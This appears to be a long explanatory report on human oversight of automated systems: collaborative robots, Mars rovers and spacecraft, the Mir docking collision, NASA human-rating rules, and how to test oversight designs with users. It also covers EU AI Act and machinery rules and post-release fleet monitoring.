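Ding and colleagues kept the certified parts of their system outside the robot. The robot's own obstacle detection could also stop it, but they left this out of their safety case. When they interrupted communication in 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare. They do not claim that the whole system meets the safety level its external parts can reach, because nobody has established how often the balancing software fails.

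A human shape also suggests abilities that the robot may not have. People may assume that a robot with two eyes sees whatever a person facing that way would see, and that one with five fingers can hand over a cup of tea without spilling it. Someone might therefore step close behind it, or let it help a frail relative out of a chair. The evidence for this is indirect. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites a review which found that neither a human-like appearance nor explanations consistently brought trust into line with reliability. Designers should therefore not expect a human shape to help people judge what the robot can do, although the review does not prove that such a shape always causes overreliance.

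A plainer body might avoid the problem with little downside when the job doesn't require a face. A robot that needs a face should demonstrate its limits during setup, for example by showing the owner which nearby areas its sensors don't cover.

*Humanoid Factors* (2026) recommends judging humanoid robots by human-centred benchmarks rather than by how many tasks they complete, and making clear how much initiative the robot has. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes a simulated arm that estimates how reliable its human partner is and takes control when the partner repeatedly fails. That might suit an assembly line, but at home, someone who is slow to button a coat may want to finish it without help, so the robot should offer help and wait for an answer.

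### Robots that stop too often

Larger safety margins take up more floor space. In the worked example, slower perception software raised the safety distance from 1.09 to 1.61 metres, which increases the area of a circle around the robot from 3.7 to 8.1 square metres. If colleagues often walk through that area, the robot will keep stopping for people who don't intend to approach it. Bricher and Müller also point out that integrators often hold the robot to the lowest permitted speed everywhere in the workspace, which delays work even when a collision is unlikely.

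Their alternative combines the two protections. The robot works fast while people are far away. When someone comes close, it slows down instead of stopping, to a speed at which contact would be within the limits. The software also distinguishes people from other moving objects, and one part of the body from another. In a screw-driving task, this cut cycle time by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment. However, they tested few people on only one kind of task and describe the system as a feasibility study that is not certified for use.

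A conventional scanner reacts to any object, but software that ignores trolleys because they are not people might also ignore a person bent over one. Until such software has a proven detection rate, the robot should slow down for anything it cannot identify.

People adapt to a robot that interrupts them, and may learn to walk around its sensors or switch off a safeguard to meet a production target. German accident insurers estimated in 2006 that people had temporarily or permanently defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines. Most of those machines were not robots, but the motive is the same.

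Stopping does not always resolve a conflict, because a robot and a person can halt in front of each other in a corridor, each waiting for the other to pass. A robot that slows early and keeps to one side may avoid this without coming any closer to the person.

Integrators should record every stop during the first weeks of use and check which ones protected someone. If most did not, they can move a walkway, shield the sensor from passing traffic or add a slower zone before the stopping zone, but they should not shorten the calculated distance. Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how often their system stops without cause, and a factory should know that figure before it relies on staff to leave the light curtain on.

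## How do the guidelines change for spacecraft?

A remote assistant can usually respond to a driverless taxi within seconds, but nobody on Earth can respond that quickly to a spacecraft at Mars. Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes each way.

Suppose the delay is 20 minutes and a rover starts driving towards soft sand at noon. Controllers see the first sign of trouble at 12:20, and a stop command sent at once arrives at 12:40. By then Perseverance, NASA's newest Mars rover, could have driven about 100 metres at its top speed of about 4.2 centimetres a second. About every two years, controllers can't help at all for about two weeks, because Mars passes behind the Sun and NASA stops sending commands to its spacecraft there.

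Designers therefore need protections that don't rely on a human takeover. People check plans before sending them, and software on the spacecraft enforces limits while the plans run. If something serious goes wrong, the spacecraft puts itself into a safe state and sends a report for people to read later.

### Four levels of autonomy

*Space segment operability* (ECSS, 2025), a standard for European space projects, describes four levels at which an uncrewed spacecraft can carry out its mission. The examples in the table are illustrative.

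| Level | How the spacecraft operates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Controllers command it in real time, and it can do little by itself except protect itself | A controller switches on a satellite's camera |
| E2 | It follows a stored schedule that people planned on Earth | The camera takes a picture at 14:00 and another at 14:10 |
| E3 | It responds to events with procedures that people prepared | If a picture shows a dust storm, the spacecraft takes ten more |
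| E4 | It receives goals and makes or changes its own plan | Told to map the storm, it works out when to turn, take pictures and recharge |

Unlike the scales for dividing work between a person and a machine, these levels describe how much people on Earth decide in advance. E1 is useless for anything urgent at Mars. At E2, controllers can read every command before sending it, but at E4 the plan doesn't exist yet, so they can check only the goals, the limits and the planning software.

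### Safe mode, and reports for a later reader

In safe mode, a spacecraft typically stops its scientific work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. ECSS requires the spacecraft to reach a stable, safe condition from any starting condition and to remain able to communicate with the ground by radio. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that the spacecraft be able to survive in safe mode for at least ten days longer than the longest period it spends behind the Sun. Only people on the ground may start the return to normal operation.

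Most spacecraft can wait more easily than a car in a motorway lane, because a probe can usually coast for weeks without harm. It can't wait while landing or braking into orbit, when stopping the engine may destroy the mission. For those phases, designers have to ensure that the spacecraft can finish the manoeuvre despite a fault.

A spacecraft also loses days of work each time it enters safe mode, so the standard asks spacecraft to handle small faults locally and reserve safe mode for faults that affect a critical function of the whole system. A single reading must not trigger the response, and fault detection must be independent of normal control, for example by using different sensors. Controllers must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off, and in normal operation a function they switch off stays off until they restore it. The original MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX,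 which acted on one sensor and restarted by itself, would have broken several of these rules.

Controllers may wait 44 minutes for a spacecraft at Mars to respond to a request for more information, so the original report should contain what they need. ECSS requires each anomaly report to identify the problem, give the time and include the data that triggered the alert. That data can be a snapshot or a history, but a history is usually more useful because it shows what led to the fault.

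For example, a rover's controllers learn very little from the alert "wheel fault." They would learn more from a report that the right rear motor drew too much current for four seconds, and that the rover stopped and will stay still until it receives a command. If the report included the previous minute of readings, controllers might be able to choose a repair without another exchange of messages. The software should also avoid repeating the same alert every second, because the repeats could hide a more important one.

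### When Remote Agent stopped giving commands

In May 1999, NASA tested E4 autonomy on Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to try out new technology. Controllers gave goals to a program called Remote Agent. One part turned the goals into a plan, another issued the commands, and a third compared the spacecraft's readings with a model to diagnose faults. According to NASA, the probe was more than 96 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal took over five minutes to arrive.

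SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which carries a status report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), describes how the software ran the spacecraft successfully for nearly a day and resolved a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. on 18 May, the team noticed that the software had not shut down the ion engine as expected. Some of the software was still working, but the part that issued commands had suspended.

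The cause was a timing fault between two processes in that part of the software. One process checked whether an event had happened and, if not, waited for a signal. If the other process sent the signal in the brief gap between the check and the wait, the first process missed it. Each process then waited for the other, and neither could continue. The fault had not appeared in thousands of runs on the ground, although computer scientists had used mathematical analysis to find the same kind of error in an earlier version of the program.

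The team's first clue to the stall was that the engine stayed on, and someone had to check the plan to see that this was wrong. A separate timer that expects a regular signal from every part of the software can report directly when one part stops sending it. The stall did little harm because the engine could safely keep running and controllers could return the probe to conventional software.

A second run on 21 May met the remaining objectives. Remote Agent missed a confirmation involving the ion engine, but SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* reports that it continued the rest of its plan and correctly sent no more commands to the engine. This is a good response when software cannot confirm a component's state, provided leaving the component alone is safe.

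JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) presented the test as a success. A later talk, *The Remote Agent Experiment* (2012), agreed that the technology had succeeded but called the experiment "a political disaster" that had discouraged NASA from flying another autonomous mission. That is one participant's explanation, and NASA did use onboard planning software on an Earth-observing satellite from 2003. Still, fear of a public failure may help explain why agencies often prefer to check a finished plan on Earth.

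### AI-planned drives on Mars

NASA used AI to plan two drives by its Perseverance rover on Mars, on 8 and 10 December 2025. Human planners normally choose the rover's waypoints, which are fixed locations where it starts a new set of instructions. For these drives, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave the task to Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Particle.news' *NASA Publishes Details After Perseverance Completes First AI-Planned Drives on Mars* reports that the model analysed images and elevation data from orbit, and that the rover drove 210 metres and then 246 metres.

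Before sending the commands, engineers ran them on a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables to make sure the commands were compatible with its flight software. They also reviewed the routes, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that they made only minor changes. In one place, ground-level images, which the model had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely.

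This change shows why human and simulator checks are both useful. A simulator can reveal that a command would turn a wheel too far, but if its map leaves out a patch of soft sand, the simulated rover will drive across it without trouble. A reviewer with other pictures may notice the sand. The review would be much weaker if the reviewer saw only the data the AI had used.

NASA says the routes were made "without the input of human route planners". This is accurate for the first draft, but readers could take it to mean that nobody checked the routes. People on Earth approved the commands, so the AI planning did not itself make the rover more autonomous in flight. In ECSS's terms, a rover that follows an uploaded plan is at E2, whether a person or an AI wrote the plan.

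Two successful drives are too few to show how often the AI would choose a dangerous route. A mistake is also serious, since nobody can tow a rover out of the sand. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never got free. If AI speeds up route drafting, the team should use some of the time saved to review the routes.

### The information missing on Mir

A crew on board can respond without delay, but it still needs the right information. On 25 June 1997, an uncrewed Progress cargo ship hit the Russian space station Mir while Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering the ship by remote control. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Progress ships normally docked automatically using a Ukrainian system called Kurs, but Russia could no longer afford it and was starting to use a manual system, TORU, instead.

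Tsibliyev used TORU to steer the approaching ship from inside Mir, using hand controls and a picture from a camera on the ship. He had no reading of the ship's distance or speed because controllers had left the radar off. They suspected that it had interfered with the camera picture during a failed test in March. Tsibliyev had to judge the approach from the size of Mir on his screen, and the station was hard to make out against the clouds below. His two crewmates looked for the ship through the windows but did not see it until it was close.

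A hypothetical example shows how hard this judgement is. A station 30 metres wide appears 5 centimetres wide on the pilot's screen when the ship is 1,000 metres away. Ten seconds later, its image is 5.15 centimetres wide if the ship is closing at 3 metres a second and 5.26 centimetres at 5 metres a second. The pilot has to notice a difference of about one millimetre. But if the ship can brake at 0.05 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop from the lower speed and 250 metres from the higher one, so it may be too late to stop by the time the difference in speed is obvious.

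The ship punctured a module called Spektr, and air began to leak out. SpaceNews reports that the crew cut cables so they could seal off the module, which left Mir with only about half its power. The station was also spinning. According to NASA's *Progress Collision*, the American astronaut Michael Foale held his thumb up to a window and used the stars to estimate the spin. The crew radioed his estimate to Moscow, and controllers fired Mir's engines to stop it.

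Energia, the company in charge of Mir, concluded that crew errors were the main cause. Ryumin (1997) presented this finding to NASA in *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)*, but acknowledged that earlier precautions had apparently been insufficient. This weakens the case for blaming the commander. The designers and controllers had given him a task that depended on speed but no display of speed, and his last formal training in the manoeuvre was before his launch in February.

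A remote docking display should show distance and closing speed from a source other than the camera. The ship should enforce a speed limit that falls as it gets closer, and back away if it loses the picture or the measurements. Mission planners should cancel the approach if any of these protections is missing.

### What NASA requires on crewed spacecraft

A "human-rated" spacecraft is one that NASA has certified to carry people. The rules are in NASA directive NPR 8705.2, but in December 2023 NASA moved the technical requirements, unchanged, into a separate standard. That standard, *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023), requires the crew to be able to manually control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points). Choosing from a list of options that the automatic guidance offers does not count as manual control.

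The rule has an exception for roughly the first 100,000 feet of a launch, where even a small departure from the planned path could break the vehicle. Manual control adds nothing if the only safe option is to follow the guidance.

Crews must also be able to override high-level automation, such as a change of mode or an automatic abort, as long as switching to manual control would not cause a catastrophe. During launch, the system must start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because people may not react in time. The crew and ground controllers must each be able to start an abort too.

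Several other requirements make these powers usable:

- The crew must be able to tell where the spacecraft is, what condition it is in and what it is doing, and must receive alerts about faults in critical systems.
- Engineers must test the displays, windows and other aids for manual flying in a cockpit.
- An undamaged spacecraft must normally score 1, 2 or 3 on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which test pilots rate how easy a craft is to fly from 1 (best) to 10.
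- One accidental action by an operator must not cause a catastrophe, even if another part of the system has already failed.
- When an uncrewed ship manoeuvres close by, the crew must be able to monitor its path and at least tell it to stop, continue or move away.

The last requirement covers the situation on Mir. It asks for simple commands that a person can give without steering the ship.

A second standard, NASA-STD-3001, sets rules for living and working in space, and NASA (2026) issued the latest revision of its human factors volume in July. NASA limits how long displays may lag behind events, both when the crew flies by hand and when it monitors time-critical automated flight. A person watching an automatic docking on a delayed display might step in too late or correct an error that the computer has already fixed. Editions before 2023 also required automated systems to show their status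 and to let the crew override or shut them down. NASA rewrote that group of rules in 2023.

### Flying Orion by hand

The Artemis II mission, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, tested whether people could fly NASA's Orion spacecraft. Orion does most of its own piloting, including large engine burns. About three hours after launch on 1 April, the crew turned the capsule around and manoeuvred it near the rocket's detached upper stage, which carried a target about two feet across.

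NASA reports that the crew completed the test in about 70 minutes. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) describes it as the first time anyone had flown Orion manually and says the craft handled beautifully with pilot Victor Glover at the controls. NASA wanted the results for later missions, in which Orion will have to dock with other spacecraft.

Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen took turns flying the spacecraft on the fourth day of Artemis II. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*, they spent 41 minutes trying two thruster modes, one for both turning the craft and moving it in any direction, and the other for turning only. Starlust's *Artemis II mission update* reports that managers cancelled a third session, planned for 8 April, to make room for a propulsion system test.

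These flights are good evidence that trained people can control Orion when it is working normally. They don't show how well a crew would do after a failure, with alarms sounding and part of the display missing. The astronauts had also trained recently, unlike a crew that reaches Mars after more than six months in space.

### Crews without prompt help

Astronauts on the International Space Station can call on a large team of specialists and get an answer within seconds. Jeremy Frank and colleagues at NASA (2013) tested what happens when the answer takes longer. Crews in a mock-up habitat dealt with routine work, equipment failures and medical emergencies with communication delays of up to five minutes. Workload generally rose with the delay for both the crew and the controllers.

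The researchers then gave both groups text messaging, better displays of procedures and better tools for handling alarms. These tools reduced workload, and crews no longer reported more work when the delay rose from 50 seconds to five minutes. Written messages help because the reader can reread them, while someone who misses a spoken answer has to wait through another full delay.

Kintz and colleagues (2016) studied three astronauts on the space station and 18 support staff, who did some tasks with a 50-second communication delay each way. The delay reduced well-being and the quality of communication, and increased stress and frustration. Interviews suggested that it caused the most trouble in tasks that required a lot of discussion. The study included only three astronauts and used self-reported results, so it can't show how many more mistakes a crew would make.

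Both experiments suggest that designers should give the crew the information that specialists on Earth would use to diagnose a fault, including recent readings, likely causes and the effects of each repair. A message to Earth should state what the crew has tried and what it will do if no answer arrives by a certain time. This exchange is too slow for any problem that could kill the crew within the communication delay. A NASA software handbook says that functions which keep the crew alive must not depend on communication with Earth or on a crew that may be absent or incapacitated.

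### Is manual control a good backup?

Manual control is most valuable when something happens that the designers did not expect. In 1969, Neil Armstrong steered the Apollo 11 lander past a field of boulders that the automatic landing system could not detect. Foale's estimate of Mir's spin was a similar improvisation. NASA also defends its prescriptive rules by arguing that engineers cannot validate calculations of how reliable a spacecraft will be. It acknowledges that manual control is always among the most disputed requirements.

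People lose skills they don't use, which is Bainbridge's first reason for not relying on manual control. Spaceflight adds a physical problem. Moore and colleagues (2019) tested eight astronauts on the day they returned from about six months on the space station. In a moving simulator, the astronauts were much worse at operating a vehicle than before, and they struggled to do two things at once. A comparison group on the ground had the same gap between tests, so lack of practice was probably not the main cause. The astronauts recovered within four days, but a crew landing on Mars may need to fly or drive before then.

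Manual control can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent, as on Mir. Slides from a workshop on spacecraft ground systems, GSAW (2020), list common rules for automation and objections to them. One rule is that a person should always have final authority, and the objection is that "This is not always the safest way". According to the slides, people can handle only control tasks that change less than about once a second. No amount of practice would let a person stabilise a rocket that would break up in half a second.

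Manual backup is worth having for slow manoeuvres in which the crew can see the distance, the speed and the effect of each command. Docking usually qualifies, because the ship can stop and wait. For fast manoeuvres, a second automatic system of a different design is a better backup, and the crew should be able to choose between the two systems if there is time.

Crews on long missions should practise on board, with the real hand controls connected to a simulator, and cover failures as well as normal flights. Before a manual docking, the pilot should pass a recent test in the simulator. If they don't pass, the crew can use the automatic system, let someone else fly or wait. Designers should also provide commands that need very little skill, such as "hold" and "back away", because a tired astronaut who has not flown for seven months may still be able to use them safely.

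## How can a team test whether the design works?

NASA's rule on how well a crewed spacecraft must handle includes a pass mark, but many guidelines for cars and robots don't. If the whole guideline is "the user should know the system's limits", a carmaker can add a paragraph to the manual and report that it has complied. To test whether users know the limits, a team needs a task, a measure of performance, and a score below which the design fails.

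### Turning a guideline into a test

Take a hypothetical car with partial automation that does not brake for stationary vehicles above 100 km/h, much like the 2022 Ford Mach-E. The team could write the requirement like this:

| Part of the requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Participants | 46 ordinary drivers who have used the system for two weeks, with only the information that a buyer gets |
| Knowledge task | Read eight short descriptions of traffic, four within the car's limits and four outside them, and say whether the car would brake by itself |
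| Driving task | Supervise the car in a simulator at 110 km/h until the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car six seconds away |
| Measures | Number of correct answers, and whether the driver brakes or steers with at least three seconds left |
| Pass mark | At least 45 of the 46 get seven or more answers right and respond in time |

A car at 110 km/h covers 92 metres in three seconds and needs 78 metres to stop under firm braking at 6 metres per second squared. Four of the eight descriptions are of situations within the car's limits, so someone who always answers "it won't brake" scores only four. Someone who guesses has about a 4% chance of getting seven or more right.

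The team needs both tasks because they reveal different faults. Drivers who don't know the limit need better information, but a clearer manual won't help those who know it and still respond late, because their problem is attention or time.

The team should set the pass mark before the trial and base it on what happens to people who fail. Passing this test would support a claim that at least 90% of similar drivers can cope. That might be tolerable if emergency braking protects most of the rest. If the driver is the only safeguard, one failure in ten is far too many, and the team should change the car.

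### Choosing which failures to test

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that can arise even when every component works. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draw the system as a set of control loops. In the car's loop, the driver gets information from the road and the display, forms a belief about what the car will do, and acts on it. For each action, the analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe.

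| The driver's braking | Example |
|---|---|
| Does not happen | The driver expects the car to brake for a stopped vehicle |
| Happens when it is dangerous | The driver brakes hard for a shadow with a lorry close behind |
| Happens too early or too late | The driver looks up from a screen and brakes one second before impact |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The driver feels the car slow, assumes it has taken over, and releases the pedal |

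Analysts then look for the causes. In the first example, the driver may have watched the car slow for moving traffic all morning and concluded that it would also slow for a stopped vehicle. The team could respond by capping the speed or adding a warning, and it can now test this specific failure with real people. Analysts can also add managers to the diagram, such as those at Uber who rarely checked on their test operators.

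STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this will happen. It can also produce hundreds of scenarios, and analysts who have never watched the work will miss some. *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems* (Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar worry from a 2024 workshop, where several experts thought existing models of human error needed adapting for autonomous operations.

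Few projects study the surrounding work. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 demonstration projects in fields from farming to shipping. Only one, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, used a method for understanding the wider work system, with observations and interviews. Another project called its framework "human-centred" because it predicted how drivers would take over control, but Preston and colleagues note that it focused on the algorithm. All 22 came from one research programme, so the proportion elsewhere may differ.

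### Measuring awareness and trust

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in the 1980s, tests what a person knows at a given moment. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks a driver, for example, whether there is a vehicle on the left, what the car is controlling, and whether they will need to slow down in the next ten seconds. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's records.

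SAGAT requires freezing the scene partway through, so it is mostly suited to simulators rather than real roads. It also relies on memory, so a driver who forgets a fact gets the answer wrong even if they could have checked the mirror in half a second. People who expect questions may look around more than usual. Some researchers leave the displays on and time the answers instead, but answering then becomes an extra task. SAGAT is good for comparing two displays, but it can't show that a driver who knows about a hazard will act on it.

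A team should watch what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong. Trust questionnaires cost less, but the answers often don't match what people do. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good. One user accepts them all and so makes 80 correct decisions. Another accepts 72 of the good ones and rejects 14 of the 20 bad ones, making 86 correct decisions. The totals are close, even though the first user accepted all 20 bad recommendations and the second accepted only 6. The team should therefore report how often users accept good recommendations separately from how often they reject bad ones.

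FOR-DEC AI is software that helps airline crews compare options. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, quotes the software's developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, as saying that "The pilot remains the decision-maker". Experimenters could test this fairly by making the software favour a poor option on some simulated flights and counting how often crews choose a different one.

### Injected failures and long trials

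An injected failure is a fault that the experimenter causes on purpose, such as making the car ignore a stopped vehicle. It has to include the alarms and confusing readings that would come with the real fault. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX left these out. Only the first failure surprises each participant, because they then watch for the next one. A trial with 30 people and ten failures each therefore gives 30 useful results about surprise, not 300.

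The team should keep recording well after the person takes over. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task. In takeover studies, people made their first input in under three seconds on average, so a test that ends at that input could miss most of the difficulty.

Most experiments end before complacency appears. If a car misses a stopped vehicle once in 40,000 kilometres and its owner drives 400 kilometres a week, the first miss will come after almost two years, on average. A team can't wait that long, and it can't cause such failures on public roads. It could instead let people use the car normally for three months, then stage one failure in a simulator or on a closed track and compare their reactions with those of new users.

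Long trials have their own biases. People who dislike the system may drop out, leaving those who trust it most. Participants taken to a test track can also guess that something may be about to happen.

### What 30 people can't show

Suppose 30 people go through an injected failure and all of them recover. If the true rate of failing to recover is *p*, the chance that all 30 recover is (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 9.5%, so the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in ten. A quick approximation is the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures to recover, or 10% here.

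A fault that defeats one person in 100 would go unnoticed in 74% of such trials. The numbers grow quickly for rarer failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | People needed, with no failures among them |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

These figures apply only if the participants resemble the real users. A team learns much less from testing 30 healthy engineers than from testing 30 people of different ages, some of them tired.

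The 46-driver trial in the earlier example gives the same 10% bound as a 29-driver trial but allows one failure instead of none, so a good design is more likely to pass. If the true failure rate were 2%, the design would fail the 29-driver test 44% of the time and the 46-driver test 23% of the time.

Small trials are very good at finding common problems, so teams should run them early and often. If one user in four misreads a symbol, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the first ten participants will do so. For rare failures, teams can learn more by measuring how close participants came to failing, because 30 recoveries with four seconds to spare are much more reassuring than 30 with half a second.

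### What European law and international standards require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, covers much of the same ground as these guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must design the system so that they can "remain aware" of automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no pass mark.

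The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 could apply directly to a product like a surgical robot, although the Commission may limit it where product law already gives equal protection.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are on a separate list of products subject to only a few of the Act's provisions. EU lawmakers must take the article's requirements into account when they write the detailed rules for those sectors. A carmaker's driving software therefore doesn't have to comply with Article 14 itself, but it may later have to comply with vehicle rules that draw on it.

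The 2026 amendment moved machinery, which includes most industrial robots, to the same list. But the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's technical standards, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. Where relevant, it requires machines with some autonomy to communicate what they are going to do and why in a way that operators can understand. It also requires that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine be able to receive information from it remotely and stop it or send it to a safe position. An inspector could turn either rule into a test with users, but the regulation doesn't specify how many users have to succeed.

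EASA (2026) sorts aviation AI by its relationship with the human user. Level 1 systems assist people. Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, which EASA's 2024 guidance described as "human-AI teaming". Level 3 systems need little or no human intervention in real time. EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A team can answer that question by injecting failures, which makes it more useful than asking whether an override exists.

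EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular parts of aviation, so the proposed rules are not yet binding for cockpits.

The technical report ISO/TR 9241-810 (2020) describes the human factors problems that robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems raise, but it sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) is more useful to a test team. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, including foreseeable misuse by the driver.

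### Blaming the person in the loop

Requiring human oversight can leave someone to take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because a nominal supervisor protects the company from blame much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. Saghafian and colleagues similarly note that operators remain responsible even as they become less involved and understand less. They argue that an overseer needs both enough knowledge to understand the system and the power to intervene.

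The fatal Uber crash in Arizona fits this criticism only partly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, while the test operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had given her a long, monotonous monitoring job in which she was likely to miss a hazard, with no second person in the car and the manufacturer's emergency braking switched off. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, so she had a real chance to intervene.

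The AI Act places duties for human oversight on companies. The provider must make oversight possible, and the organisation using the system must assign people with the competence, training and authority to do it. But a company could train its staff about automation bias, record that they are "aware" of it, and point to the record after an accident. Such training may not prevent accidents, since drivers on Victor's test track who had heard about the car's limits still hit the obstacle. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

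Another reply is that people with no responsibility have less reason to pay attention. That is true of a driver who drinks or uses a phone, and it would be wrong to excuse everyone behind a wheel. But the law can limit what it excuses. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge of an authorised self-driving car from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but leaves them responsible for matters such as insurance.

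McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, argues that the human in the loop needs a real job. Test results could help show whether a person has one. If only half of attentive, ordinary users can stop a failure in the time available, the company should not count the person as a safeguard when it argues that the machine is safe. Nor should it be able to defend itself in court by saying the person failed to act. Applying these rules would require companies to disclose their trials, including those that went badly.

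### Monitoring after release

A fleet can provide a larger sample than a trial can. If 20,000 cars each issue one takeover request in a week and every driver responds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.015% on the rate of unanswered requests under that week's conditions. The company can calculate this only if the cars record every request and response, not just crashes.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they reveal problems sooner. The experts in Morozov and colleagues' report wanted companies to learn from them systematically. A company needs a fixed definition of a near miss, such as any takeover that leaves less than one second to spare. Otherwise, staff may classify awkward cases as normal driving. The company should also collect reports from users, because a sensor log won't show that a passenger was frightened or that a driver thought a different mode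 was on.

The recorded data has to include the software version, or investigators can't tell whether an update caused a problem. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For machines that learn or operate with varying autonomy, it also requires data on safety-related decisions to remain available for a year. The NTSB has asked for similar records of automation use and warnings in cars.

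Morozov and colleagues report that experts at the workshop called for rigorous, automated testing of over-the-air updates. Automated tests can replay thousands of recorded scenes through the new software overnight, but they can't show how people will respond to it. The team has to choose tests with human participants based on what the update changes.

| Change in the update | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
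| The car now brakes for stopped vehicles at up to 120 km/h instead of 100 | The knowledge task, with existing owners as well as new ones |
| Warnings sound different or come later | An injected failure, with people who have not heard the new warning |
| The steering fails less often | A long trial, because drivers may supervise it less well |
| A robot takes different paths around people | Observation of people working near it, including those who knew the old paths |

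A company can also send an update to a small part of the fleet first and compare its rate of near misses with the rest of the fleet's. Like any small trial, this can miss rare failures. If 200 cars each meet the relevant situation once and nothing goes wrong, the failure rate could still be 1.5%. The company should therefore widen the release in steps and keep the previous version ready to restore.
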